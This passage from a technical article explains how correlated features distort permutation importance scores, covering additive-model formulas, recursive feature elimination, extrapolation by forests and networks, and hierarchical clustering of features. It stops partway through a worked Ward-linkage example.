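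Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, tested whether importance becomes concentrated on one feature in a correlated group. They simulated five features with mutual correlations of 0.9 and equal effects on the target. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the group's importance kept growing. The share stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results. They attribute the growth to a slight advantage that the first feature chosen keeps in the errors later trees have to fit. Restricting each tree to a random subset of the features weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Caraker and colleagues measured SHAP importance, but permutation scores should become concentrated too, because if a model makes most of its splits on one feature, shuffling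 that feature will worsen its predictions most.

Some useful features get almost no importance. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, trained a forest to identify three varieties of wheat from seven measurements of the kernels. Compactness had an importance near zero, although it helps to tell the varieties apart. It is $4\pi$ times the area divided by the squared perimeter, and area and perimeter were both among the seven measurements. The score correctly described this forest, which hardly relied on compactness, but Zhou and colleagues consider it an error. They propose to correct it by removing a feature's correlated partners, retraining, and measuring how much the feature then adds to the accuracy. Under this method the scores of area and perimeter rose substantially and that of compactness rose a little. The score of the asymmetry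 coefficient, which is almost uncorrelated with the other features, didn't change.

### Additive models

For features that are correlated but not identical, Gregorutti and colleagues worked out the score in additive models, where

$$Y = f_1(X_1) + \dots + f_p(X_p) + \varepsilon$$

and the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the values of the features. The functions $f_j$ can be curved, but the effect of one feature can't depend on the value of another. Suppose that the model has learned this relation exactly. Shuffling $X_j$ then changes only the $j$-th term, so the earlier one-feature calculation applies with $f_j(X_j)$ in place of $aX$ and gives

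$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_j(X_j) - f_j(\tilde{X}_j))^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(f_j(X_j)\big).$$

The correlation between features doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects what $f_j$ is. The covariance of $Y$ with $f_j(X_j)$ equals the variance of $f_j(X_j)$ plus its covariances with all the other terms. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y, f_j(X_j)\big) - 2\sum_{k \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}\big(f_j(X_j), f_k(X_k)\big).$$

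A feature's score is thus its overall association with the target minus the part it shares with the other features, so any association that two features share is left out of both scores.

The result depends on the additive form and on squared error. Gregorutti and colleagues found no comparably simple formula for the misclassification rate, so their evidence for classification comes from simulations.

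### Groups of equally correlated features

If the features and the target are jointly normal with mean zero, the best prediction is linear, $f(X) = \alpha_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_pX_p$. Multiplying $Y$ by $X_j$ and averaging gives one equation for each feature,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k).$$

Now take $m$ features, all with variance 1, the same correlation $c$ with each other and the same correlation $\tau$ with a target that also has variance 1. By symmetry they have the same coefficient $\alpha$, so every equation becomes $\tau = \alpha + (m-1)c\alpha$. Solving for $\alpha$ and inserting it into $2\alpha^2$ gives

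$$\mathrm{PI} = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1 - c + mc}\right)^2.$$

If $c = 0$, each score is $2\tau^2$. As $c$ approaches 1, each score falls to $2\tau^2/m^2$, the same as for exact copies that share the weight equally. Other features that are independent of the group don't change these scores.

The table shows the scores for $\tau = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$.

| Features in the group | Score of each | Sum of the scores | Variance of the target that the group explains |
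|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.436 | 0.87 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.109 | 0.54 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 89% |
| 62 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 96% |

As a group of correlated features grows, the group as a whole predicts better, but each member's importance score falls to almost zero. Adding more measurements of the same underlying quantity therefore pushes all of them down the ranking.

Toloşi and Lengauer saw this effect in experiments before there was a formula for it. They observed, according to Gregorutti and colleagues, that the importance of correlated features depends on the size of their group, and that the features that best separate the classes don't necessarily score higher than less useful ones. They called the effect "correlation bias", but it is not a bias in the statistical sense, because an estimate can match the true permutation importance exactly and still show it.

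Gregorutti and colleagues checked the formula on forests of 1,000 trees. With two features and $\tau = 0.7$, they varied $c$ from 0 to 1, and the average score over 100 simulations followed the predicted curve. The formula also matched the forests' scores when they varied $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.85 and increased the group from 2 features to 62, in separate tests. Nobody had proved that a forest's estimated scores approach the true values when features are correlated, so this agreement was not guaranteed. Their forests considered about $\sqrt{p}$ features at each split, which encourages spreading importance across correlated features. The scores from a boosted model or a lasso could deviate much further from the curve.

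The formula applies when $c$ rises and $\tau$ stays fixed. The coefficients then have to shrink, because otherwise the features' correlation with the target would rise along with their correlation with each other. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, the importance $2\alpha^2$ doesn't depend on $c$, and Nicodemus and colleagues found that forests can even give correlated features higher scores. Studies that seem to disagree about whether correlation lowers importance have often varied different quantities.

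The sign of the correlation also matters. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target and −0.5 with each other. Both coefficients are then 1, and each score is 2, compared with 0.5 if the features were independent. Gregorutti and colleagues explain that the model needs both features in this case, because they vary in opposite directions and one can't replace the other.

### The three-feature example

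A small example with three features shows how the ranking can change. All variables are normal with variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.7 with the target. $X_3$ is independent of both and has a correlation of 0.6 with the target. For the correlated pair, $m = 2$ and $c = 0.9$, so each coefficient is $0.7/1.9 = 0.37$. The coefficient of $X_3$ equals its correlation with the target, 0.6.

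| Feature | Correlation with the target | Coefficient | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| $X_2$ | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| $X_3$ | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

$X_3$ ranks first by a wide margin, and its score exceeds even the sum of the scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$, 0.54. Yet $X_1$ alone explains 49% of the target's variance, while $X_3$ alone explains only 36%. The ranking describes the model correctly but would mislead someone who can measure only one feature.

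Leaving $X_2$ out of the model changes the ranking. The best prediction is then $0.7X_1 + 0.6X_3$, which explains 85% of the variance, compared with 88% for all three features. The scores are 0.98 for $X_1$, 0.72 for $X_3$ and 0 for $X_2$. A lasso or boosted model that relies mostly on $X_1$ would give a similar ranking. So the top-ranked feature can differ between two models with nearly the same accuracy.

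With the correlations with the target fixed at these values, the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ can't be lower than about 0.53, because the three features would otherwise explain more than all of the target's variance. At 0.53, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would score 0.42 each, so $X_3$ ranks first at every correlation possible here.

### Recomputing importance after each removal

$X_1$ scores better in the smaller model, which suggests a way to restore the order. In recursive feature elimination, the analyst computes the scores, removes the lowest-ranked feature, retrains the model, and repeats these steps until no features are left. A simpler version computes the scores once and removes features in that fixed order.

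In the three-feature example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are tied for last place. Suppose the analyst removes $X_2$ and retrains the model. $X_1$ then scores 0.98 and $X_3$ scores 0.72, so the analyst removes $X_3$ next and keeps $X_1$, the best single predictor. With the fixed order, the analyst would have removed $X_1$ next and kept $X_3$.

Gregorutti and colleagues demonstrate this with a larger version, with the same correlated pair, four independent features like $X_3$ and several irrelevant ones. They set the target's variance to 2 because so many relevant features would otherwise explain more than all of it. (The values 0.7 and 0.6, which they call correlations with the target, must then be covariances, and the formula gives the same scores as before.) In the first forest, all four independent features ranked above the pair, so the better member of the pair came fifth under the fixed order. It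 came first with recomputed scores.

They then compared the two procedures in five simulated experiments, with 100 runs of each. The table shows the average test error of models with five features. The error is the squared error in the last row and the misclassification rate in the others.

| Experiment | Scores recomputed | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Six relevant features, weakly correlated | 0.028 | 0.025 |
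| Two relevant groups of 100 features | 0.115 | 0.187 |
| Four groups of 15 and ten weaker independent features | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| 20 groups of 40, one useful feature in each | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Regression with groups of 5 and 15 | 0.681 | 0.778 |

In the regression experiment, every relevant feature had a correlation of 0.3 with the target and 0.9 with the other features in its group. The formula gives each feature in a group of five almost nine times the score of a feature in a group of 15. Following the fixed order therefore meant selecting mostly features from the small groups and missing the information in the large ones. Recomputing made no difference in the experiment with 20 groups, where 100 rows were too few to identify the useful features among 800 and both error rates were close to chance.

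The advantage is limited to models with few features. When Gregorutti and colleagues let each procedure choose the number of features with the lowest error, the two performed about equally well in all five experiments. A model with enough features can include several from the same group and still perform well.

On satellite images, the difference was larger. The task was to classify the ground cover at a pixel from 36 features, the brightness of nine neighbouring pixels in each of four spectral bands. Features from the same band were highly correlated. With five features, recomputing the scores gave an error of 13%, compared with 48% without recomputing. Across 100 runs, one of the four bands never had a feature among the first ten in the fixed order.

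An earlier comparison by Svetnik and colleagues favoured the fixed order, but it used a single real dataset and didn't examine the effect of correlation. Later work has followed Gregorutti's advice. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* (2017) notes that the R package varSelRF computes importance only once, and uses a modified version that recomputes importance at every step because of correlated features.

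Recomputing makes the result harder to interpret. Chance determines whether $X_1$ or $X_2$ is kept, and the remaining feature's final score of 0.98 includes information that both features carry. A reader who sees only the final list might conclude that the removed feature was irrelevant.

The procedure can also fail when the correlated groups are very large. Darst, Malecki and Engelman (2018), in *Using recursive feature elimination in random forest to account for correlated variables*, applied it to genetic data from 680 people with 356,341 features. They simulated the outcome, so they knew which five variants affected it directly. At each step, they removed the lowest-ranked 3% of features. One variant with few close correlates rose from rank 13,480 in the first forest to 766. But a variant on chromosome 8, which had the most highly correlated neighbours, fell from rank 50,218 to 333,504,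 and another with many such neighbours fell from 2,984 to 330,516.

A likely reason is the size of the steps. The first step alone removed more than 10,000 features, so a large group whose scores were all close to zero could lose most of its members before the scores of the remaining members could rise. Smaller steps might prevent this, but they require training more forests. Darst and colleagues trained 324 forests in about 148 hours, compared with six hours for a single forest.

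## How unrealistic permuted data distorts the scores

The formulas for divided importance assume that the model is correct for every combination of feature values, including combinations that only shuffling produces. The training data contain almost no examples of these combinations, so a trained model has to extrapolate, and its permutation scores depend partly on how the learning algorithm does this.

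The number of unrealistic rows grows quickly with correlation. In the three-feature example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and the gap between them exceeds three times its standard deviation in about one real row in 370. After $X_1$ is shuffled, 34% of rows have a gap that large. The share is 3% for a correlation of 0.5, 10% for 0.7 and 76% for 0.99.

### Why linear models are an exception

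Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, an earlier version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that extrapolation is a major reason why permutation scores mislead. Their Theorem 1 describes a case where extrapolation does no harm. For any feature $x_j$ in a linear model fitted by least squares, the training score averaged over all shuffles is $2b^2s^2$, as it was for the noise features earlier, where $b$ is the feature's coefficient and $s^2$ its variance in the training rows. Correlation with other features can affect this score only through the coefficient, because a given change in $x_j$ changes a linear model's prediction by the same amount whether or not the new value fits the rest of the row. The errors of a least-squares fit are also uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so on average they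 neither raise nor lower the score. The formula holds even if the true relation is curved.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive the same result for held-out rows, assuming the fitted coefficients equal the true ones. In their simulations, which used 3 to 12 features and 20 to 2,000 rows, the scores of linear models followed the formula closely. The scores rose with correlation, but only because the method used to correlate the features also increased their variances. Standardising the features removes this effect.

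### How a forest comes to rely on an irrelevant feature

Hooker and Mentch show what happens in a forest with an example of two features. The target is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ has no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Both features range from 0 to 1, so the real rows lie in a band along the diagonal of a square. The two corners where one feature is high and the other low are almost empty. A forest trained on such data gives weight to $x_2$ in four steps:

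1. The algorithm compares candidate features one at a time. A split on $x_2$ separates high targets from low ones almost as well as a split on $x_1$, and at some splits $x_2$ is the only one of the two among the candidates. Some trees therefore split on $x_2$.
2. The splits divide the whole square into rectangles, called leaves, and a tree predicts the average target of the training rows in each leaf. Leaves that cover an empty corner have to get their training rows from somewhere else.
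3. Take the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low. In some trees, its leaf extends upwards to rows where both features are high, and the prediction is high, which is correct. In others, the leaf extends sideways to rows where both are low, and the prediction is too low.
4. Shuffling $x_2$ moves some rows into this corner. Their true targets stay high, but the forest's average prediction falls. The loss increases, and $x_2$ gets a positive score.

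Hooker and Mentch averaged the predictions of 100 forests, each trained on 200 rows. The averaged predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$ inside the band, but on both features in the empty corners.

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0 in half of the rows and both 1 in the other half, and that the target equals $x_1$. Suppose also that half of the forest's trees split on $x_1$ and half on $x_2$. The forest then predicts every real row perfectly. Shuffling $x_2$ gives half of the rows mismatched values, for which the forest predicts 0.5. The squared error is 0.25 on those rows and 0.125 on average, so $x_2$ scores 0.125. By symmetry, $x_1$ also scores 0.125. A model that used the true relation would give $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0. The forest's score is therefore too high for the irrelevant feature and too low for the relevant one.

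This mechanism can't explain why two correlated features that both affect the target can both score too high, as Hooker and Mentch acknowledge. They add that such features carry a stronger joint signal and so attract more splits. Bladen and colleagues illustrate this with the equation

$$Y = 2X_1 + 2X_2 + 2X_3 + 2X_4 + \varepsilon,$$

where only $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated. If the correlation is very strong, $2X_1 + 2X_2$ is nearly $4X_1$, so in a search that examines one feature at a time, $X_1$ looks twice as strong as $X_3$. More splits then let the trees follow the relation more closely, especially near the ends of a feature's range, where averaging within a leaf pulls predictions towards the middle. If the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ had opposite signs, their effects would nearly cancel, and the trees would understate both.

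### Why neural networks vary away from the data

Like a tree, a neural network lacks information about the empty corners, because training reduces errors only where there are rows. As with duplicate features, the data do little to determine the constant $c$ in a term such as $c(x_1 - x_2)$, so the network's random starting weights can influence it. This term is large in the corners, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are far apart.

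Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units, on the two-feature data. The standard deviation among the networks' predictions grew sharply with distance from the real rows. This spread raises the expected squared error because deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. If the networks are right on average about a shuffled row but their predictions for it have a variance of $v$, the expected loss on that row is higher by $v$. The irrelevant feature then gets a positive score even though the networks' predictions don't depend on it on average. Hooker and Mentch suspect that the spread is related to the way high-degree polynomials swing up and down outside the range of their data, but they don't test this.

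### A simulation with ten features

To see what extrapolation does to a ranking, Hooker and Mentch generated data from

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \varepsilon,$$

with every feature uniform between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of only 0.1. All features were independent except $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. On 2,000 rows, they trained a random forest, a network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, and ranked the features from 1 (least important) to 10. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks. Since $X_1$ to $X_5$ have equal coefficients, they should share positions 4 to 8, which gives each an average rank of 6.

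With independent features, all three learners ranked the features in order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and often above $X_9$, whose coefficient is 20% larger. The linear models kept the correct order.

In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8, then varied the correlation between them and the sample size, which ranged from 100 to 5,000 rows. In small samples, any correlation made the pair look more important than $X_3$ to $X_5$, particularly in the out-of-bag scores. When the correlation was weak, more data removed the error. When it was strong, the pair's average rank (higher means more important) fell as the sample grew but never dropped below 5, although the coefficients imply 4. With strongly correlated features, adding rows still provides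 few examples where one feature is high and the other is low.

The scores in these experiments came from training or out-of-bag rows, but a later replication suggests that this isn't the main problem. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and again found inflated scores for the correlated pair in forests. Their networks, however, gave the pair about the same scores as when the features were independent. These networks explained about 99% of the variance in new data, as did the linear models, compared with 85% for the forests. So a network that fits well can also extrapolate well, at least when the true relation is a straight line. The result for forests is more robust than the one for networks.

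### Earlier studies of forests

The observation that forests favour correlated features predates the explanation by extrapolation. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, designed the twelve-feature simulation that Nicodemus and colleagues later reused. Four features are correlated and have coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Of the eight independent features, four have coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the other four have no effect. The forests scored the correlated features much higher than the four independent features with coefficients of the same size.

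Strobl and colleagues give two reasons. Correlated features are chosen for too many early splits, and the shuffle breaks a feature's links to the other features as well as to the target, so either kind of link can produce a positive score. However, a link to other features affects the score only if the model uses the feature. The exact linear model, for example, would give the fourth feature a score of zero despite its correlations of 0.9.

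Nicodemus and colleagues explain the early splits with simple regressions. A tree's first split doesn't account for other features, so it depends on each feature's individual relation to the target. In a regression on the fourth feature alone, its coefficient is $0.9 \times (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8$, while the strongest independent features keep their coefficients of −5. Later splits partly correct this, and the forest's scores fall between those of twelve one-feature regressions and those of one regression with all twelve features.

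They also set all coefficients to zero, so that no feature predicted the target. The correlated features then scored only about 0.014 higher than the others. This suggests that correlation alone creates very little importance, and mostly spreads it from features that have a real effect to features correlated with them.

Even a small difference can matter when a selection method compares scores with zero. *Boruta*, for example, compares each feature's score with those of shuffled copies of the features. It shuffles the columns one at a time, so the copies are uncorrelated and their scores lack the slight upward shift of the correlated originals. According to *ShadowVIMP*, a paper that proposes an alternative, Boruta wrongly selected up to 37% of the correlated features in a version of the twelve-feature design where no feature was informative.

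Hooker and Mentch also cite Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, for a bias towards correlated features. But its simulations drew all features independently and varied the number of categories from 2 to 20, so they tested a separate problem from correlation. When no feature was informative, the permutation scores averaged about zero but varied most for features with many categories, so in a single run such a feature could outrank a useful one.

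The distortion can be large even with plenty of data. In a recent example, Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with $Y = 2X_1 + X_3$ plus noise. Neither $X_2$ nor $X_4$ affects $Y$, but $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$, while $X_4$ is independent. The exact model would give scores of 8, 0, 2 and 0 for $X_1$ to $X_4$. A random forest's scores on held-out rows were 6.67, 0.152, 1.82 and 0.00002. The scores of the two irrelevant features differ by a factor of several thousand only because $X_2$ is correlated with $X_1$.

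The ranking is still right, and 0.152 is only 2.3% of the score of $X_1$. With boosted trees, $X_2$ got less than 0.1% of the score of $X_1$. But the corrected 95% interval for $X_2$ over ten refits excluded zero, so an analyst who selected every feature with a significantly positive score would keep $X_2$. The algorithm does use $X_2$, but the analyst would be wrong to conclude that it affects the target.

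### Deflated or inflated?

Some studies of correlated features report scores that are too low, and others report scores that are too high. Often they are comparing the scores with different things. Suppose that

$$Y = 2X_1 + 2X_2 + 2X_3 + \varepsilon,$$

where each feature has a variance of 1, $X_3$ is independent, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are so strongly correlated that one can replace the other. All the models in the table predict real rows about equally well. In the forest, half of the trees use only $X_1$ from the pair and the other half only $X_2$.

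| Model and scoring | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with the true coefficients | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Forest, scored as a whole | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Forest, scored tree by tree | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Model that uses only $X_1$ from the pair | 32 | 0 | 8 |

The forest's tree-by-tree score of 16 for $X_1$ is deflated compared with the 32 it would get if the dataset didn't contain $X_2$. But $X_3$ has the same coefficient as $X_1$ and scores 8, so the score of $X_1$ is inflated relative to that of $X_3$. Out-of-bag scoring works tree by tree, which may be one reason why the inflation in Hooker and Mentch's simulation was strongest with that method.

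How correlation between features affects their scores depends on what a simulation holds fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues fixed each feature's correlation with the target, so the exact score falls as the features become more correlated. Strobl and colleagues, like Hooker and Mentch, fixed the coefficients, which keeps the exact score constant but makes each feature's correlation with the target rise. For example, if both features have a coefficient of 0.37, increasing the correlation between them from 0 to 0.9 raises each one's correlation with the target from 0.37 to 0.7. A forest chooses its early splits by that correlation, so its scores can rise even though the exact score doesn't change.

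Much of the remaining distortion depends on the learner and how far it extrapolates. Additive linear models extrapolate without distortion, forests blend the effects of correlated features in regions without training data, and networks can do well or badly depending on the fit. Stronger correlation between features and smaller samples make the errors larger.

Correlated features may look inflated partly because the independent features they are compared with score too low. Bladen and colleagues found that forests' scores stayed fairly close to the linear formula when features were correlated but fell clearly below it when all features were independent. Independent features may also score too low in a dataset that contains both kinds, but these simulations can't confirm this, because all features in a dataset had the same coefficient and the same correlations.

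### Checking for unrealistic rows

A scatterplot of two features, with the shuffled rows drawn over the real ones, usually shows unrealistic combinations at once. With more features, the analyst can standardise the columns and measure the distance from each held-out row to its nearest training row, before and after the shuffle. If a large share of the shuffled rows are farther from their nearest training row than 99% of the real rows are, the model is extrapolating. The distance works best with only the shuffled feature and its correlated partners, because a mismatch between two features barely changes a distance calculated over 50.

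Unrealistic rows distort the scores only if the model makes strange predictions for them, so the predictions need checking too. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by comparing the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling. They trained three models on the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. A linear regression with a product term for every pair of features was the most accurate on held-out rows ($R^2 = 0.92$), followed by a neural network (0.85) and a random forest (0.80).

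In the regression, the feature ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, had a permutation importance of about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so with ZN shuffled, the model did far worse than if it had predicted the average value for every house. Its predictions also had a long tail that was absent on the real rows. When Borgonovo and colleagues replaced ZN with values that fitted the other features, its score fell to 0.72, while the forest's scores changed much less. Conditional scores are lower than permutation scores even for an exact model, because they leave out shared information, but the tail of extreme predictions shows that the regression model was also extrapolating.

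Theorem 1 does not rule out this problem because a model can include products of features. If two features are never large together, their product is always small in the training data, and its coefficient can be badly wrong without much effect on the fit. Shuffling creates rows where the product is large, so the wrong coefficient can cause large errors that you could not detect from the model's high accuracy on real rows.

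An individual conditional expectation curve plots the model's prediction for one row as a single feature varies. Hooker and Mentch draw the curve solid where the feature's value is plausible given the row's other features and broken elsewhere. If the curves are nearly flat along the solid parts and steep along the broken ones, the feature's score comes mostly from extrapolation.

### What unrealistic rows can still reveal

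Permutation importance describes one fitted model, including its predictions for unusual rows, which analysts sometimes need to know about. If a faulty thermometer starts reporting random values from its usual range, the live data will contain the same kind of mismatched rows that shuffling creates, and the score estimates how much the fault will increase the model's error. A conditional score would underestimate this increase, because it is calculated with thermometer values that still agree with the other sensors.

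This defence fails for combinations of feature values that the model will never receive. Two models can make identical predictions for every possible patient and still get different feature rankings, because permutation can create impossible patients, such as pregnant men, for whom their predictions differ. That difference in rankings is irrelevant to someone who wants to know which features help to predict real cases.

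Nicodemus and colleagues defend the forest's preference for correlated features on other grounds, arguing that it helps to locate the right region in a first screening of the genome. Genetic markers are usually correlated because they lie close together on a chromosome, so a marker with no effect of its own may score highly because it is near one that has an effect. This matters less in screening, where the aim is to find the region and any of its correlated markers can point to it. Nicodemus and colleagues also warn that the same preference can produce spurious signals if the aim is to pick out the individual markers that matter.

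## Grouping correlated features by hierarchical clustering

Many of the distortions described so far arise because the analyst shuffles one feature while its correlated partners stay in place. Hierarchical clustering finds sets of features that the analyst can treat as one unit, either by scoring each set as a whole or by keeping a single feature from it. The procedure has five steps:

1. On the training rows, measure the association between every pair of features.
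2. Turn each association into a distance that is small when the association is strong, such as 1 − |Spearman correlation|.
3. Start with every feature as its own cluster, and merge the two closest clusters.
4. Compute the distance from the new cluster to each of the others with a linkage rule, and repeat the merging until one cluster remains.
5. Draw the merges as a dendrogram, a tree in which the height of each join is the distance at which it happened, and cut the tree at a chosen height. Features that join below the cut form a cluster.

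For 50 features, this takes 1,225 correlations and 49 merges. The target plays no part in it.

Many Python users know the procedure from scikit-learn's example *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*. It computes Spearman correlations, converts them to distances as 1 − |correlation|, applies Ward linkage, and cuts the dendrogram at a height of 1, chosen by visual inspection. Each of these choices affects the clusters, and Ward linkage with a cut at 1 can group features that are only weakly correlated.

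The example also computes the correlations on all rows, including the test rows. This does little harm as long as the clustering ignores the target, but the clusters should be set before new cases arrive. In *SeqMaestro*, a program that looks for predictive features in DNA and RNA sequences, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) build the clusters without the held-out rows, even though they note that grouping without labels does not affect the error rates of later tests. Following the same rule takes no extra effort. In cross-validation, it means building a new tree for every fold, so the clusters may differ between folds.

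### Measuring association

The best correlation measure depends on how the model uses a feature's values. A decision tree uses only their order, so Spearman's coefficient suits forests and boosted trees. If two columns have a Spearman correlation of 1, a tree can use either in place of the other. But if their Pearson correlation is only 0.76, as in the earlier example, a Pearson limit of 0.8 would put them in separate clusters. Pearson's coefficient is better for a linear model, which can't apply the nonlinear transformation needed to turn one column into the other.

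*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) recommends Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Tau is the share of row pairs in which the two features move in the same direction, minus the share in which they move in opposite directions. A limit chosen for one of the three coefficients can't simply be reused for another, because their scales differ. For normally distributed features with a Pearson correlation of 0.7, Spearman's coefficient is 0.68 and Kendall's is 0.49.

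All three can be zero for a U-shaped relation, such as the one between temperatures spread evenly around zero and their squares, even though a forest can get the information in the squares from the temperatures. *Hierarchical variable clustering based on the predictive strength between random vectors* (Fuchs and Wang, 2023) uses a measure that detects such relations. It is 0 only if two variables are independent and 1 only if the first determines the second. The order of the variables matters, because a temperature determines its square but the square doesn't determine the temperature's sign. To get a distance, Fuchs and Wang subtract the measure in each direction from 1 and multiply the two results, which gives zero if either variable determines the other. Values of the measure between 0 and 1 have no fixed meaning, as they concede, so it is hard to say where to cut the tree.

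### Categorical features

Neighbourhood in the house data has no order, so none of the correlation coefficients applies to it directly. *ClustOfVar* (Chavent, Kuentz and colleagues, 2011), an R package for clustering features of mixed types, measures the association between a categorical and a numerical feature by the correlation ratio, the share of the numerical feature's variance that lies between the categories. If neighbourhood accounts for 60% of the variance in floor area, the ratio is 0.6. This corresponds to a squared correlation, so we compare its square root, 0.77, with a correlation limit. For two categorical features, the package uses the squared canonical correlation, which is the highest squared correlation that any numerical coding of the categories can produce.

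Many models need categorical features split into indicator columns, one for each category. These columns belong in one group, but the correlations between them can be weak. With four equally common categories, any two indicators have a correlation of only −1/3. Saveliev and colleagues had this problem with DNA data, where four indicators record which base is at each position. They grouped the four by hand and clustered only the other features.

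### Turning correlations into distances

The distance 1 − |ρ| is small for strong negative correlations as well as strong positive ones. Chavent and colleagues illustrate this with the results of 41 decathletes. Long jump and 400 metres are negatively correlated, because good athletes jump far and run the 400 metres in a short time, but the two events still end up close together. A model can learn the same thing from either event. With the distance 1 − ρ, two features with a correlation of −0.8 would be 1.8 apart, farther than two uncorrelated features, at 1.

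The sign of the correlation matters again if the analyst averages the features in a cluster. The average of two standardised features with a correlation of −0.8 has a variance of only 0.1, because they mostly cancel. Flipping the sign of one feature before averaging raises the variance to 0.9.

The table compares four distances.

| Distance | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.8 | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
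| 1 − \|ρ\| | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | can fail |
| √(1 − \|ρ\|) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | holds |
| √(1 − ρ²) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | holds |
| √(½(1 − ρ)) | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 | holds |

The triangle inequality requires that the distance between two points is never longer than the route through a third. Chen, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *On triangle inequalities of correlation-based distances for gene expression profiles*, show that 1 − |ρ| violates it for the columns (6, 4, 9), (6, 9, 5) and (3, 10, 7). The first is 0.077 from the second, and the second is 0.339 from the third, but the first and third are 0.679 apart. Chen and colleagues also prove that √(1 − |ρ|) satisfies the inequality. van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, had already shown that the last two distances in the table satisfy it.

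For most linkage rules the violation matters little. Single and complete linkage depend only on the order of the distances, and the first three distances in the table always order the pairs in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that 1 − |ρ| and its square root performed about equally well in hierarchical clustering of real gene data. Clusters based on the square root split up somewhat less often under resampling, but that test clustered tumour samples, not the features of a predictive model. The plain 1 − |ρ| is easier for a reader to convert back into a correlation.

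### Linkage rules

When a cluster has more than one member, its distance to another cluster can be defined in several ways. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a member of one and a member of the other, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs.

Suppose that F and G have a correlation of 0.9, F and H 0.85, and G and H 0.6. F and G merge first. Their cluster is then 0.15 from H by single linkage, 0.275 by average linkage and 0.40 by complete linkage. If the analyst cuts at 0.3, intending to group features with correlations of at least 0.7, H joins under single and average linkage but stays out under complete linkage.

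Complete linkage thus guarantees that every pair inside a cluster meets the limit. Saveliev and colleagues use it for this reason, with a limit of 0.8. Features in different clusters can still exceed the limit, as F and H do with a correlation of 0.85. With single linkage, no two features in different clusters can exceed the limit, but features in the same cluster may be much more weakly correlated. An analyst who keeps one feature per cluster needs complete linkage, because the kept feature has to stand in for the others. Single linkage is better suited to shuffling whole clusters, because correlation between clusters makes the shuffled rows unrealistic.

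Average linkage is a compromise and guarantees neither. *Machine learning reveals common features of unconventional superconductors with high transition temperatures* (2026) groups 147 features by average linkage with a cut at 0.3, and equates this with a correlation of 0.7. That threshold applies to the average over the pairs at each merge, so individual pairs can have a lower correlation, as G and H do.

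### Five features by hand

Features A and B have a correlation of 0.95, and C and D have a correlation of −0.80. Every correlation between the two pairs is 0.3 in absolute value, and E has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the other features. The distances 1 − |ρ| are therefore 0.05 between A and B, 0.20 between C and D, 0.70 between features in different pairs, and 0.90 between E and each of the others.

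Ward linkage, the rule in scikit-learn's example, merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The Python library SciPy, which performs the clustering in that example, computes the distance $D$ from a cluster $R$ to the union of two others, $P$ and $Q$, from

$$D^2 = \frac{(n_P + n_R)\,D_{PR}^2 + (n_Q + n_R)\,D_{QR}^2 - n_R\,D_{PQ}^2}{n_P + n_Q + n_R}.$$

Here $n_P$ is the number of features in $P$, and $D_{PR}$ is the distance between $P$ and $R$ before the merge. After A and B have merged, their distance to C is

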